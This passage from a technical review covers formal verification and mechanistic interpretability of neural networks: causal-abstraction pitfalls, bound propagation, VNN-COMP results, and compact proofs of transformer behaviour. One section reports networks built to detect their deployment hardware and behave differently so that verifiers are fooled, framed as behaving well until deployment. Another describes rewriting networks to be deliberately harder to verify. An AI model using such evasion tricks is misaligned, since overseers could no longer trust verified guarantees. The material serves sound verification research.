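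Sutter and colleagues prove that if causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output.

A layer that preserves the whole input contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's intermediate values, so a flexible enough map can compute them itself. After a swap, the map can also produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The network then passes the test even if it never computed those values.

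The researchers found such maps in practice by training neural networks to act as reversible alignment maps. On the task with two pairs, these maps reached an IIA of over 80% for a network with random weights. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of choosing the right name. Models of every size they tried reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. An untrained model cannot solve the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

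Linear maps gave much more plausible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only after full training. On the task with two pairs, a linear map worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. The flexible map worked almost perfectly in all of them, so a researcher using it would have learned nothing about where the network computes each comparison.

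### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the problem of multiple explanations by asking the narrower question of whether two networks work in the same way. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all of those networks, so the method generates a sample. It starts with two networks and makes variants of each by changing components outside the circuit for the task. It then checks whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear function can convert one into the other. The score is 1 if the variants are equally likely to resemble either network, and 0 if they always resemble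 their own original more closely.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers with known programs. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting, and they made 100 transformers for each program. Pairs of transformers with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs with a sorting program and a counting program.

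On the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research, which found different circuits in the two families. The results also suggest that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters works the same way as one with 2.8 billion. If so, researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one.

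That would save a lot of work, but it wouldn't transfer a proof from one model to the other. The score comes from 200 sentences and ten variants of each model, and it doesn't limit how far the two models' outputs can differ on a given input. The method also requires a list of the components outside the circuit, so it depends on earlier patching experiments. Sun and Toneva do prove limits on how different two interpretations can be, based on the similarity of the networks' activations. These limits become loose when an interpretation is so vague that very different circuits can implement it.

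### Making the tests stricter

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear alignment maps. This excludes the maps that work on untrained networks, but it assumes the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so a linear test could reject a correct description. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. For verification, someone would need to understand and check the map too, so it would at least have to count as part of the description.

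Another response is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem only shows that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting that may not work on unseen inputs. A useful test would probably need inputs that differ more from the ones used to train the map than their held-out examples did, because the untrained language models still scored 100% on those examples.

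Combining tests seems more promising, because a description that passes one may fail another. The simple description of the 2-SAT neurons worked well as a replacement for them but predicted their states poorly. In GPT-2, patching alone made a direction look important, but examining the weights showed that this was misleading. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six circuits from earlier research for whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues also recommend checking explanations against several criteria. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since a rival with one extra neuron might still be the right one.

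Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique or match the network's normal workings. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and others defended distributed alignment search against Makelov's criticism partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour, but not for Filan's purpose, which requires knowing what the network will do after deployment, when nobody is patching it.

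Stricter tests of this kind still rely on samples, so a description can pass and still fail in an untested case, such as the most damaging replacement value. The same is true of the sampled circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked.

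## Proving properties of a module with a verifier

A verifier avoids the gaps that sampling leaves by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. Hadad and colleagues frame the question as whether any input meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. If no such input exists, the network has the desired property. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

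For example, take the module from the self-driving car:

m(a, b) = 1.02·ReLU(a − b) + 0.99·b

Suppose the brakes can only handle signals up to 1.1. The input condition is that a and b both lie between 0 and 1, and the unsafe condition is m(a, b) > 1.1.

### Bounding the output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network step by step:

- a − b lies between −1 and 1.
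- ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1.
- 1.02·ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1.02.
- 0.99·b lies between 0 and 0.99.
- The output lies between 0 and 2.01.

The true maximum is 1.02, at a = 1 and b = 0. The limit of 2.01 is valid but much too high, because it adds the largest values of two terms that can't be large together. The first term reaches 1.02 only when b is 0, and the second reaches 0.99 only when b is 1. The method therefore can't determine whether the output ever exceeds 1.1.

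Linear relaxation does better by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual approach, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear function plus a range of possible errors. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is always within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25. Putting a − b in place of z gives

m(a, b) = 0.51a + 0.48b + 0.255, with an error of at most 0.255 either way

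The largest possible value is now 1.5. This is closer to the truth because the two effects of b partly cancel, but it is still above 1.1.

The same idea is enough to prove the developers' original rule, that the output never falls more than 0.05 below either reading. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, and so

a − m(a, b) ≤ (1 − 1.02α)·a + (1.02α − 0.99)·b

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is too weak to be useful. With α = 1 it is at most 0.03, which is enough, and with α = 0.975 it is at most 0.01, the exact answer. The second half of the rule is easier to prove because m(a, b) is never less than 0.99b. Building a good verifier depends largely on choosing these lines well, and a method called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its limits.

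Limits on the outputs can also show that a classifier is robust. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, use the example of a network that recognises traffic signs. If the lowest possible score for "Stop" is higher than the highest possible score for every other sign, no permitted change to the picture can alter the answer. If the ranges overlap, the network may still be robust, because the limits may be too loose. Wang and colleagues also check a narrower property by comparing "Stop" only with a particularly dangerous alternative, such as "60 kph".

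### Splitting into cases

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. This is called branch and bound. For the car module, it is enough to split on the sign of a − b:

- If a is at least b, the output is 1.02a − 0.03b, which is at most 1.02.
- If a is less than b, the output is 0.99b, which is at most 0.99.

The output therefore never exceeds 1.02, which proves that the brakes never receive a signal above 1.1. If the brakes could only handle signals up to 1, the first case would have led to the counterexample a = 1, b = 0.

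Splitting removes the approximation because a ReLU is exactly linear when the sign of its input is known. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, a verifier can skip most of them. Some neurons never change sign within the domain, so the verifier doesn't need to split them. And once it can prove the property from the limits with only some of the signs fixed, it doesn't need to split that case further. If the network has only a few inputs, dividing the input ranges may work better than splitting on neurons.

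Another approach is to write the whole network as a set of constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables can take only whole values. If y = ReLU(z) and z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ δ, y ≤ z + 1 − δ

where δ is either 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver temporarily allows δ to take any value in between, the last two constraints together give y ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. This is the upper edge of the linear relaxation above, so the two methods are closely related.

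SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine arithmetic with logical reasoning. They treat each ReLU, with input z and output y, as a choice between "z is positive and y = z" and "z is not positive and y = 0". When a combination of choices is impossible, the solver can record the reason and skip other combinations that fail for the same reason.

All of these methods are sound in theory, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, because it may end without an answer. Splitting every uncertain neuron is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

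A verifier can also check a description, provided the description is itself a small network, such as Bollig's exact network for the maximum, ReLU(a − b) + b. Subtracting it from the module leaves 0.02·ReLU(a − b) − 0.01·b. Plain interval arithmetic bounds this between −0.01 and 0.02, which proves the tolerance of 0.02 without any splitting. Bounding the two networks separately would give ranges of 0 to 2.01 and 0 to 2, which would only place the difference between −2 and 2.01. The first bound is tight because both networks contain the neuron ReLU(a − b), and few real modules share a neuron with their description in this way.

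### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and applied it to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These networks have since become a standard test, with 45 networks of about 13,000 parameters each and ten properties, for 186 problems in total. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

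These problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The networks had the required property in 139 cases and violated it in the other 47.

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools entered, and the main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets. In 2025, there were eight teams and 16 main sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

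The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | What the verifier had to show | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
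| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence classifier gives the same class throughout a region | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories obey fixed rules | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't alter its class | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
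| VGG-16 | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The overall figure of 94% is hard to interpret. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, and without them the figure is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the problems. But the designers of several sets removed the problems that a basic method could solve, so a result of 160 out of 200 doesn't mean that the verifier fails on 20% of ordinary pictures.

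The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGG-16 set. Difficulty depends partly on how much the input may change, what kinds of layers the network has and how developers trained it.

Training a network to be verifiable can make it less accurate. One set in the competition uses image classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The most successful classifier trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classifies 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the verifier can prove that no such change alters the correct answer. When developers trained the same design to resist changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this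 kind of training, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts on six classifiers ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

Most of the properties concern robustness or numerical limits, but the applications are varied. They include predicting when an aircraft part will need replacing, keeping a power grid within its limits and stabilising a quadrotor.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the specification language released in 2026, makes it easier to check modules because it allows several networks in one specification. A specification could therefore state directly that a module and its description agree. With the old version, designers had to build many comparisons into the network itself. For example, in an aircraft taxiing controller, they passed the inputs through to the output layer so that a rule could refer to both inputs and outputs.

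### Transformers and language models

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Suppose a head averages two positions with weights w and 1 − w. If both positions hold the number 1, the average is always 1. Interval propagation bounds the two weights separately, so it allows both to be 0 or both to be 1, and the result could be anything from 0 to 2. Attention weights also involve exponentials, which, unlike ReLU, are not piecewise linear.

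The vision transformers in VNN-COMP had only two or three layers, with three attention heads in each. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Even on these small, simplified networks, α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of the 200 problems, which allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to trust. The designers had already removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be detected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

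For language models, even stating a useful domain is difficult. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every text in the domain. Practical verification therefore needs a structured domain, such as the strings that fit a formal pattern.

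The same paper argues against relying on a general limit on a model's sensitivity. Such limits become very loose over many layers. If each of 12 layers can at most double a change in its input, the limit for the whole model is a factor of 4,096, even if the change hardly grows at all. Training a model to meet a tight limit would also prevent its attention heads from focusing sharply on particular positions, which many algorithms need them to do.

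The safeNLP problems avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The verifier checked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 cases, although these points may not correspond to real sentences. A rewording that nobody generated might also fall outside the box.

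Some recent work deals with complete language models, but only in very small regions around a given input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. It examines whether the model's prediction stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent a given text. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 allowed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, the researchers found none by sampling and attack, but the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. The researchers judged the factor by samples, so the result is not a worst-case guarantee.

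*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof about closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. But the proof concerns a circuit that the researchers built, and the model's original mechanism remains alongside it. The proof covers only a declared set of prompts and a restricted set of possible next tokens, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

Memory is another obstacle. Standard bound-propagation tools need to fit all the weights and the coefficients of the linear approximations on a single graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Vorobyov and Ilyushin are adapting techniques used to train large models so that the weights and coefficients can be split across several processors.

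That may allow verifiers to run on larger models, but it doesn't tighten the limits. A model with a trillion weights is about 13 million times larger than the vision transformers on which the best tool still often fails. Nothing here comes close to proving a broad claim about how a frontier language model behaves on realistic text. Small modules inside such a model are more plausible targets, if someone can state which inputs reach them.

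### What the hardness results imply

*Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* credits the Reluplex paper with showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample, which no known method can do efficiently in every case. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, like the equivalence problem described earlier.

The SAT ReLU problem set shows where the difficulty comes from. Each network encodes a 3-SAT problem, which is like the earlier 2-SAT problem but has three variables in each clause. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem.

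The construction represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The network must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, which it can do with a second output that sums ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

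The formula can therefore be true exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

A particular network may still be easy to verify. The SAT ReLU formulas had up to 100 variables, which allow up to about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, yet four tools solved all 100 problems. Some designs are also easier to verify than others. The competition includes two-level lattice networks, for example, because specialised algorithms can verify them quickly.

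How hard a network is to verify can depend on how it computes its function, not just on the function itself. The tool Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they give the same outputs but are harder to verify. Suppose the input z to a ReLU neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron outputs z unchanged, so a verifier can treat it as exactly linear. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), and in this form the verifier has to handle two neurons that could be either active or inactive. The verifier PyRAT solved only 78% of the problems in the Relusplitter set, although α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

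Developers following Filan's proposal might be able to replace a network that is hard to verify with an equally capable one that is much easier to verify. But a network could also be needlessly hard to verify, by accident or by design.

Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out a useful partial answer either. The limit of 0.03 for the car module was three times the true value but still enough to prove the rule. An incomplete verifier can return "don't know" on hard cases, one of the three verdicts Filan imagined. The theory doesn't determine how often that would happen on trained networks.

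Finding the circuit to verify can also be hard. Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2025 that many forms of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case. Here too, researchers can pursue a weaker goal, looking for a faithful circuit with at least one indispensable component instead of the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues explain that binary search can find such a circuit with a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components, so 1,000 components would need about ten checks. However, each check may itself be a hard verification problem, and the circuit may contain many unnecessary components.

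### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN's error was on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

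Vibecheck had no incorrect answers, although its developers built it in two months using an AI coding tool. This result is encouraging but hardly satisfies Filan's requirement for trusted algorithms. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they generally accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

It would be better if each verifier wrote out its proof, so that a much simpler program could check it. DeCompCert's validators play a similar role for recovered source code. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

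### Real numbers and deployed networks

Even a correct proof usually treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers usually store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest.

Suppose one neuron adds 100,000,000 to its input x and the next step subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the result is x. In common 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers of this size are 8 apart, so adding 0.7 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and the result is 0. If x were the reading from a car's obstacle detector, the module would lose a reading of 0.7, despite a proof, valid for exact arithmetic, that it passes x on. The order of operations also matters, because a computer that cancelled the two large numbers before adding x would return 0.7.

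Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this weakness. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the limits hold for the exact output, from practical soundness, where the limits hold for the output that the deployed computer produces. Practically sound limits are considerably harder to compute, especially if the order of operations can vary from run to run.

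Networks built to fool a verifier are relevant to Filan's concern about systems that behave well until after deployment. The trigger for the change in behavior could be the deployment hardware itself, which no condition on the network's inputs would cover. These networks are not evidence that ordinary training produces the same fault.

Rounding can also cause problems without any deception, when a module's output lies close to the limit. The car module's exact maximum is 1.02, so "the output never exceeds 1.02" is true, but a rounded calculation might give 1.0200001. VNN-COMP now checks every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. If rounding pushes the output just into the unsafe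 region, the counterexample counts as genuine, even when the property holds in exact arithmetic.

A margin can absorb small rounding errors. The car module stays within its 0.05 rule with 0.04 to spare, so a rounding error of one in a million would be harmless. Someone still has to prove that the error is that small on the hardware used, and the example with 100,000,000 shows that this isn't guaranteed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for robustness. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* proves its result for exact fractions and compares them with 32-bit runs, but this does not guarantee identical results on every processor.

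## Proving that a description accounts for the network

A verifier can prove that a module's output stays within a limit even if nobody knows how the module works. Filan's proposal also needs proof that the description is right and that nothing it leaves out can invalidate the conclusion. Two lines of research come close to this. Research on compact proofs starts from a human explanation of a network and measures how much the explanation shortens a proof about the network's performance. Certified circuit discovery uses a verifier to find, without a prior explanation, a small part of the network that provably reproduces the whole network's output.

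### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues introduced compact proofs using 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The models give their answer at the last position, and they find it in two steps:

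1. The head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, more or less regardless of which number comes last.
2. The head copies what it attends to. If it attended only to one number, that number's score would be about 22 points above the others on average.

In the sequence (10, 23, 52, 40), the number 52 gets over two million times as much attention as 40, so the head copies 52 almost perfectly. The sequence (52, 51, 51, 51) is much harder. The head gives 53% of its attention to 52 and 47% to the three copies of 51, so 52 scores only about 1.5 points higher than 51. The last number also affects the scores without passing through the head, typically by about 2.5 points, which could change the answer when the scores are close.

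The explanation is also slightly wrong. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although this rarely matters because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers has a small effect too.

### Turning the explanation into a theorem

Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form

average of f(correct answer, model's output) ≥ b

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. In principle, f could be any score with a precise rule, such as whether an output satisfies a specification.

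Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and calculates b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. People write the argument once for each network design, and running the program then completes the proof for a particular model. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

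A program that always returns 0 gives a valid proof that is very short but useless. At the other extreme, a program that runs the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. This brute-force proof involves no understanding of the model, so a high guarantee alone is not evidence of a good explanation. The researchers therefore look for a high guarantee that comes from a short proof.

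### Assuming the worst about the unexplained part

For a proof, researchers have to assume that the parts a description leaves out take the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Replacing those parts with zero, an average or a sampled value isn't enough.

Suppose that, on some input sequence, the explained part of a model scores the right answer 5 points above every wrong one. If the unexplained part can change this lead by at most 3 points, the right answer still leads by at least 2. If the smallest limit we can prove is 6 points, the proof can't count the sequence as correct, even if the real change is only 0.1.

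The researchers' second proof, after brute force, avoids running the model on every sequence. For example, with the sequence (40, 12, 25, 30), and ignoring the small effects of order, whether the model scores 40 above a particular wrong answer depends on a sum with one term for each position. Each term depends only on the number at that position and the last number. If the term for 12 raises the wrong answer's relative score more than the term for 25 does, replacing the 25 with a second 12 lowers the right answer's score relative to the wrong one. If the term for 25 raises it more, replacing the 12 with a second 25 has the same effect. So if the model is right on both (40, 12, 12, 30) and (40, 25, 25, 30), it must be right on (40, 12, 25, 30) too.

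The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) such combinations, and the proof assumes the worst order for each. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so the researchers call it the cubic proof. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and gives the guarantee of about 95.3% mentioned earlier.

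Sub-cubic proofs go further by considering only pairs of numbers, of which there are 4,096, so they rely more on the explanation. Attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. But it counts a sequence as a failure if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. This rule alone would count 6.1% of all sequences as failures if "too close" meant a difference of 1, and 11.9% if it meant a difference of 1 or 2.

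Considering pairs separately can also produce worst cases that can't occur. Suppose the lead of the right answer is the sum of two terms, 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. The sum is z, so the lead can't fall below −1. Minimising the terms separately gives 0 for the first (at y = 0) and −11 for the second (at y = 1), for a total of −11. Moving the second term's average over z, which is −10y, into the first term turns the terms into 0 and z. Their minimums are 0 and −1, which add up to the true minimum. This trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with roughly the same amount of computation.

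| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

These figures are averages over the 151 models, and each guarantee is itself an average over sequences. The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each group, so Gross and colleagues can also derive a guarantee for any other distribution of valid sequences. The cubic proof in effect certifies that the model is correct on about 95% of sequences. It leaves some 790,000 undecided, although the model gets most of those right too.

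### What a loose bound means

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up after accepting the proof's account of the model's structure. A black box that turns each of 64 tokens into two numbers has 128 unexplained dimensions.

The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a black box that produces 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof separates the model into five tables. Three have 64 rows and 64 columns, such as the table of how strongly each possible last number attends to every other number. The other two describe the effects of position and are much smaller. All five tables together have 12,800 entries, consistent with the reported figure of about 2¹⁴.

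More understanding went with shorter proofs but also with looser bounds. The bounds were looser because shorter proofs simplify the model more, and almost any simplification loses something. Among proofs of the same kind and length, more understanding went with tighter bounds.

Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with a simplified version in which attention depends on a number's size in a single fixed way. The simplified version matches the original very closely in some models and less closely in others. Across the 151 models, closer matches tended to give higher guaranteed accuracy. In the simplest group of these proofs, the closeness of the match accounted for about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

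At a fixed length, a loose bound suggests that the description leaves out more of what the model does. When the unexplained part is larger, its worst-case values can affect the output more, and the proof leaves more sequences undecided. But a bound can also be loose when the description is good, because the proof may overestimate how several small errors combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention table one at a time, instead of simplifying the finished table, the estimated error grew by orders of magnitude and the guarantee became trivial, even though the actual error was small.

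The proofs also showed that the direct effect of the last number hardly depends on what that number is, since replacing the effect with its average over all possible last numbers barely changed the bound. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to handle the copying step, which they link to not understanding how the weights implement it.

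### Longer sequences and larger models

Brute force is feasible with only four numbers, so nobody needs a shorter proof. The researchers trained 604 more models, some of which had to find the largest of up to 20 numbers. There are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers between 0 and 63, and checking them all would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true average, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

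This is good evidence that an explanation can make a proof possible where exhaustive checking is not. However, the number of inputs grew while the models still had one layer and performed the same simple task. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can scale to larger networks. They argue that the main obstacle is understanding large networks well enough, and that compact proofs can measure this understanding. They also do not account for the difference between exact arithmetic and the computer's rounded numbers, but they expect existing methods to resolve this.

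### Comparing rival explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any other method. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Such grading is most useful when researchers disagree about how a network works.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, apply it to such a disagreement. Two earlier research teams had studied the same networks and proposed different algorithms. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. The main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

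One small part of the network is simple enough to follow by hand. A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps, and odd otherwise. Let s be +1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones. Apart from scaling, this part gives each candidate answer z the score

s(z) × (1 − |s(x) − s(y)|)

It computes the distance between s(x) and s(y) with two ReLU neurons, as in the example at the start of this report. If x and y are both even or both odd, the distance is 0 and even candidates score higher. If one is even and the other is odd, the distance is 2, the bracket becomes −1, and odd candidates score higher. This rule is correct, but it only narrows 120 candidates to 60. Other parts of the network use sets of vectors that each rearrangement permutes, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

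According to Wu and colleagues, all these parts share a property that both earlier teams had missed. To a good approximation, the score of z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. In an idealised network that has the property exactly, the right answer outscores the others by the same margin for every x and y, so one calculation of the margin covers all 14,400 pairs.

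The verification program builds this idealised network from the explanation. It then calculates the margin and an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. The program counts a pair as correct only if the margin is large enough to absorb a difference of that size.

The explanation is a separate input to this program. A bad or even false explanation can make the bound useless but cannot push it above the true accuracy. As with DeCompCert, people would therefore need to trust only the program that checks the explanation, not where the explanation came from.

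The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the calculation was three times as fast as brute force. Wu and colleagues could not find a proof that was both informative and shorter than brute force when they used only the earlier explanations. These results support the new explanation for the networks with high bounds. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may give too low a bound. The saving is also small compared with the factor of four million in the work on largest numbers.

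### Explaining an MLP

The transformers that found the largest number had no MLP, although MLPs are common in language models and hard to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so the answer for 40 and 30 is 11.

The model places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It then averages the points for a and b, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. The MLP has to double this angle to get the direction of a + b. Earlier researchers had run the MLP on every pair of inputs and confirmed that it does this. That check is conclusive for such a small model, but it doesn't explain how 512 ReLU neurons double an angle.

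Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its contribution to the score of a candidate answer c is the area of a thin rectangle. The height of the rectangle is

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

where k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, with angles spread evenly around the circle, the rectangles would add up to exactly

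(2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer. The real network has a finite number of neurons, but their angles are spread fairly evenly, and the angle in the second cosine is almost exactly twice the one in the first, as the formula requires. The researchers found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

The method has a weakness when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The model compensates by using several values of k, along with secondary frequencies that are twice the main ones.

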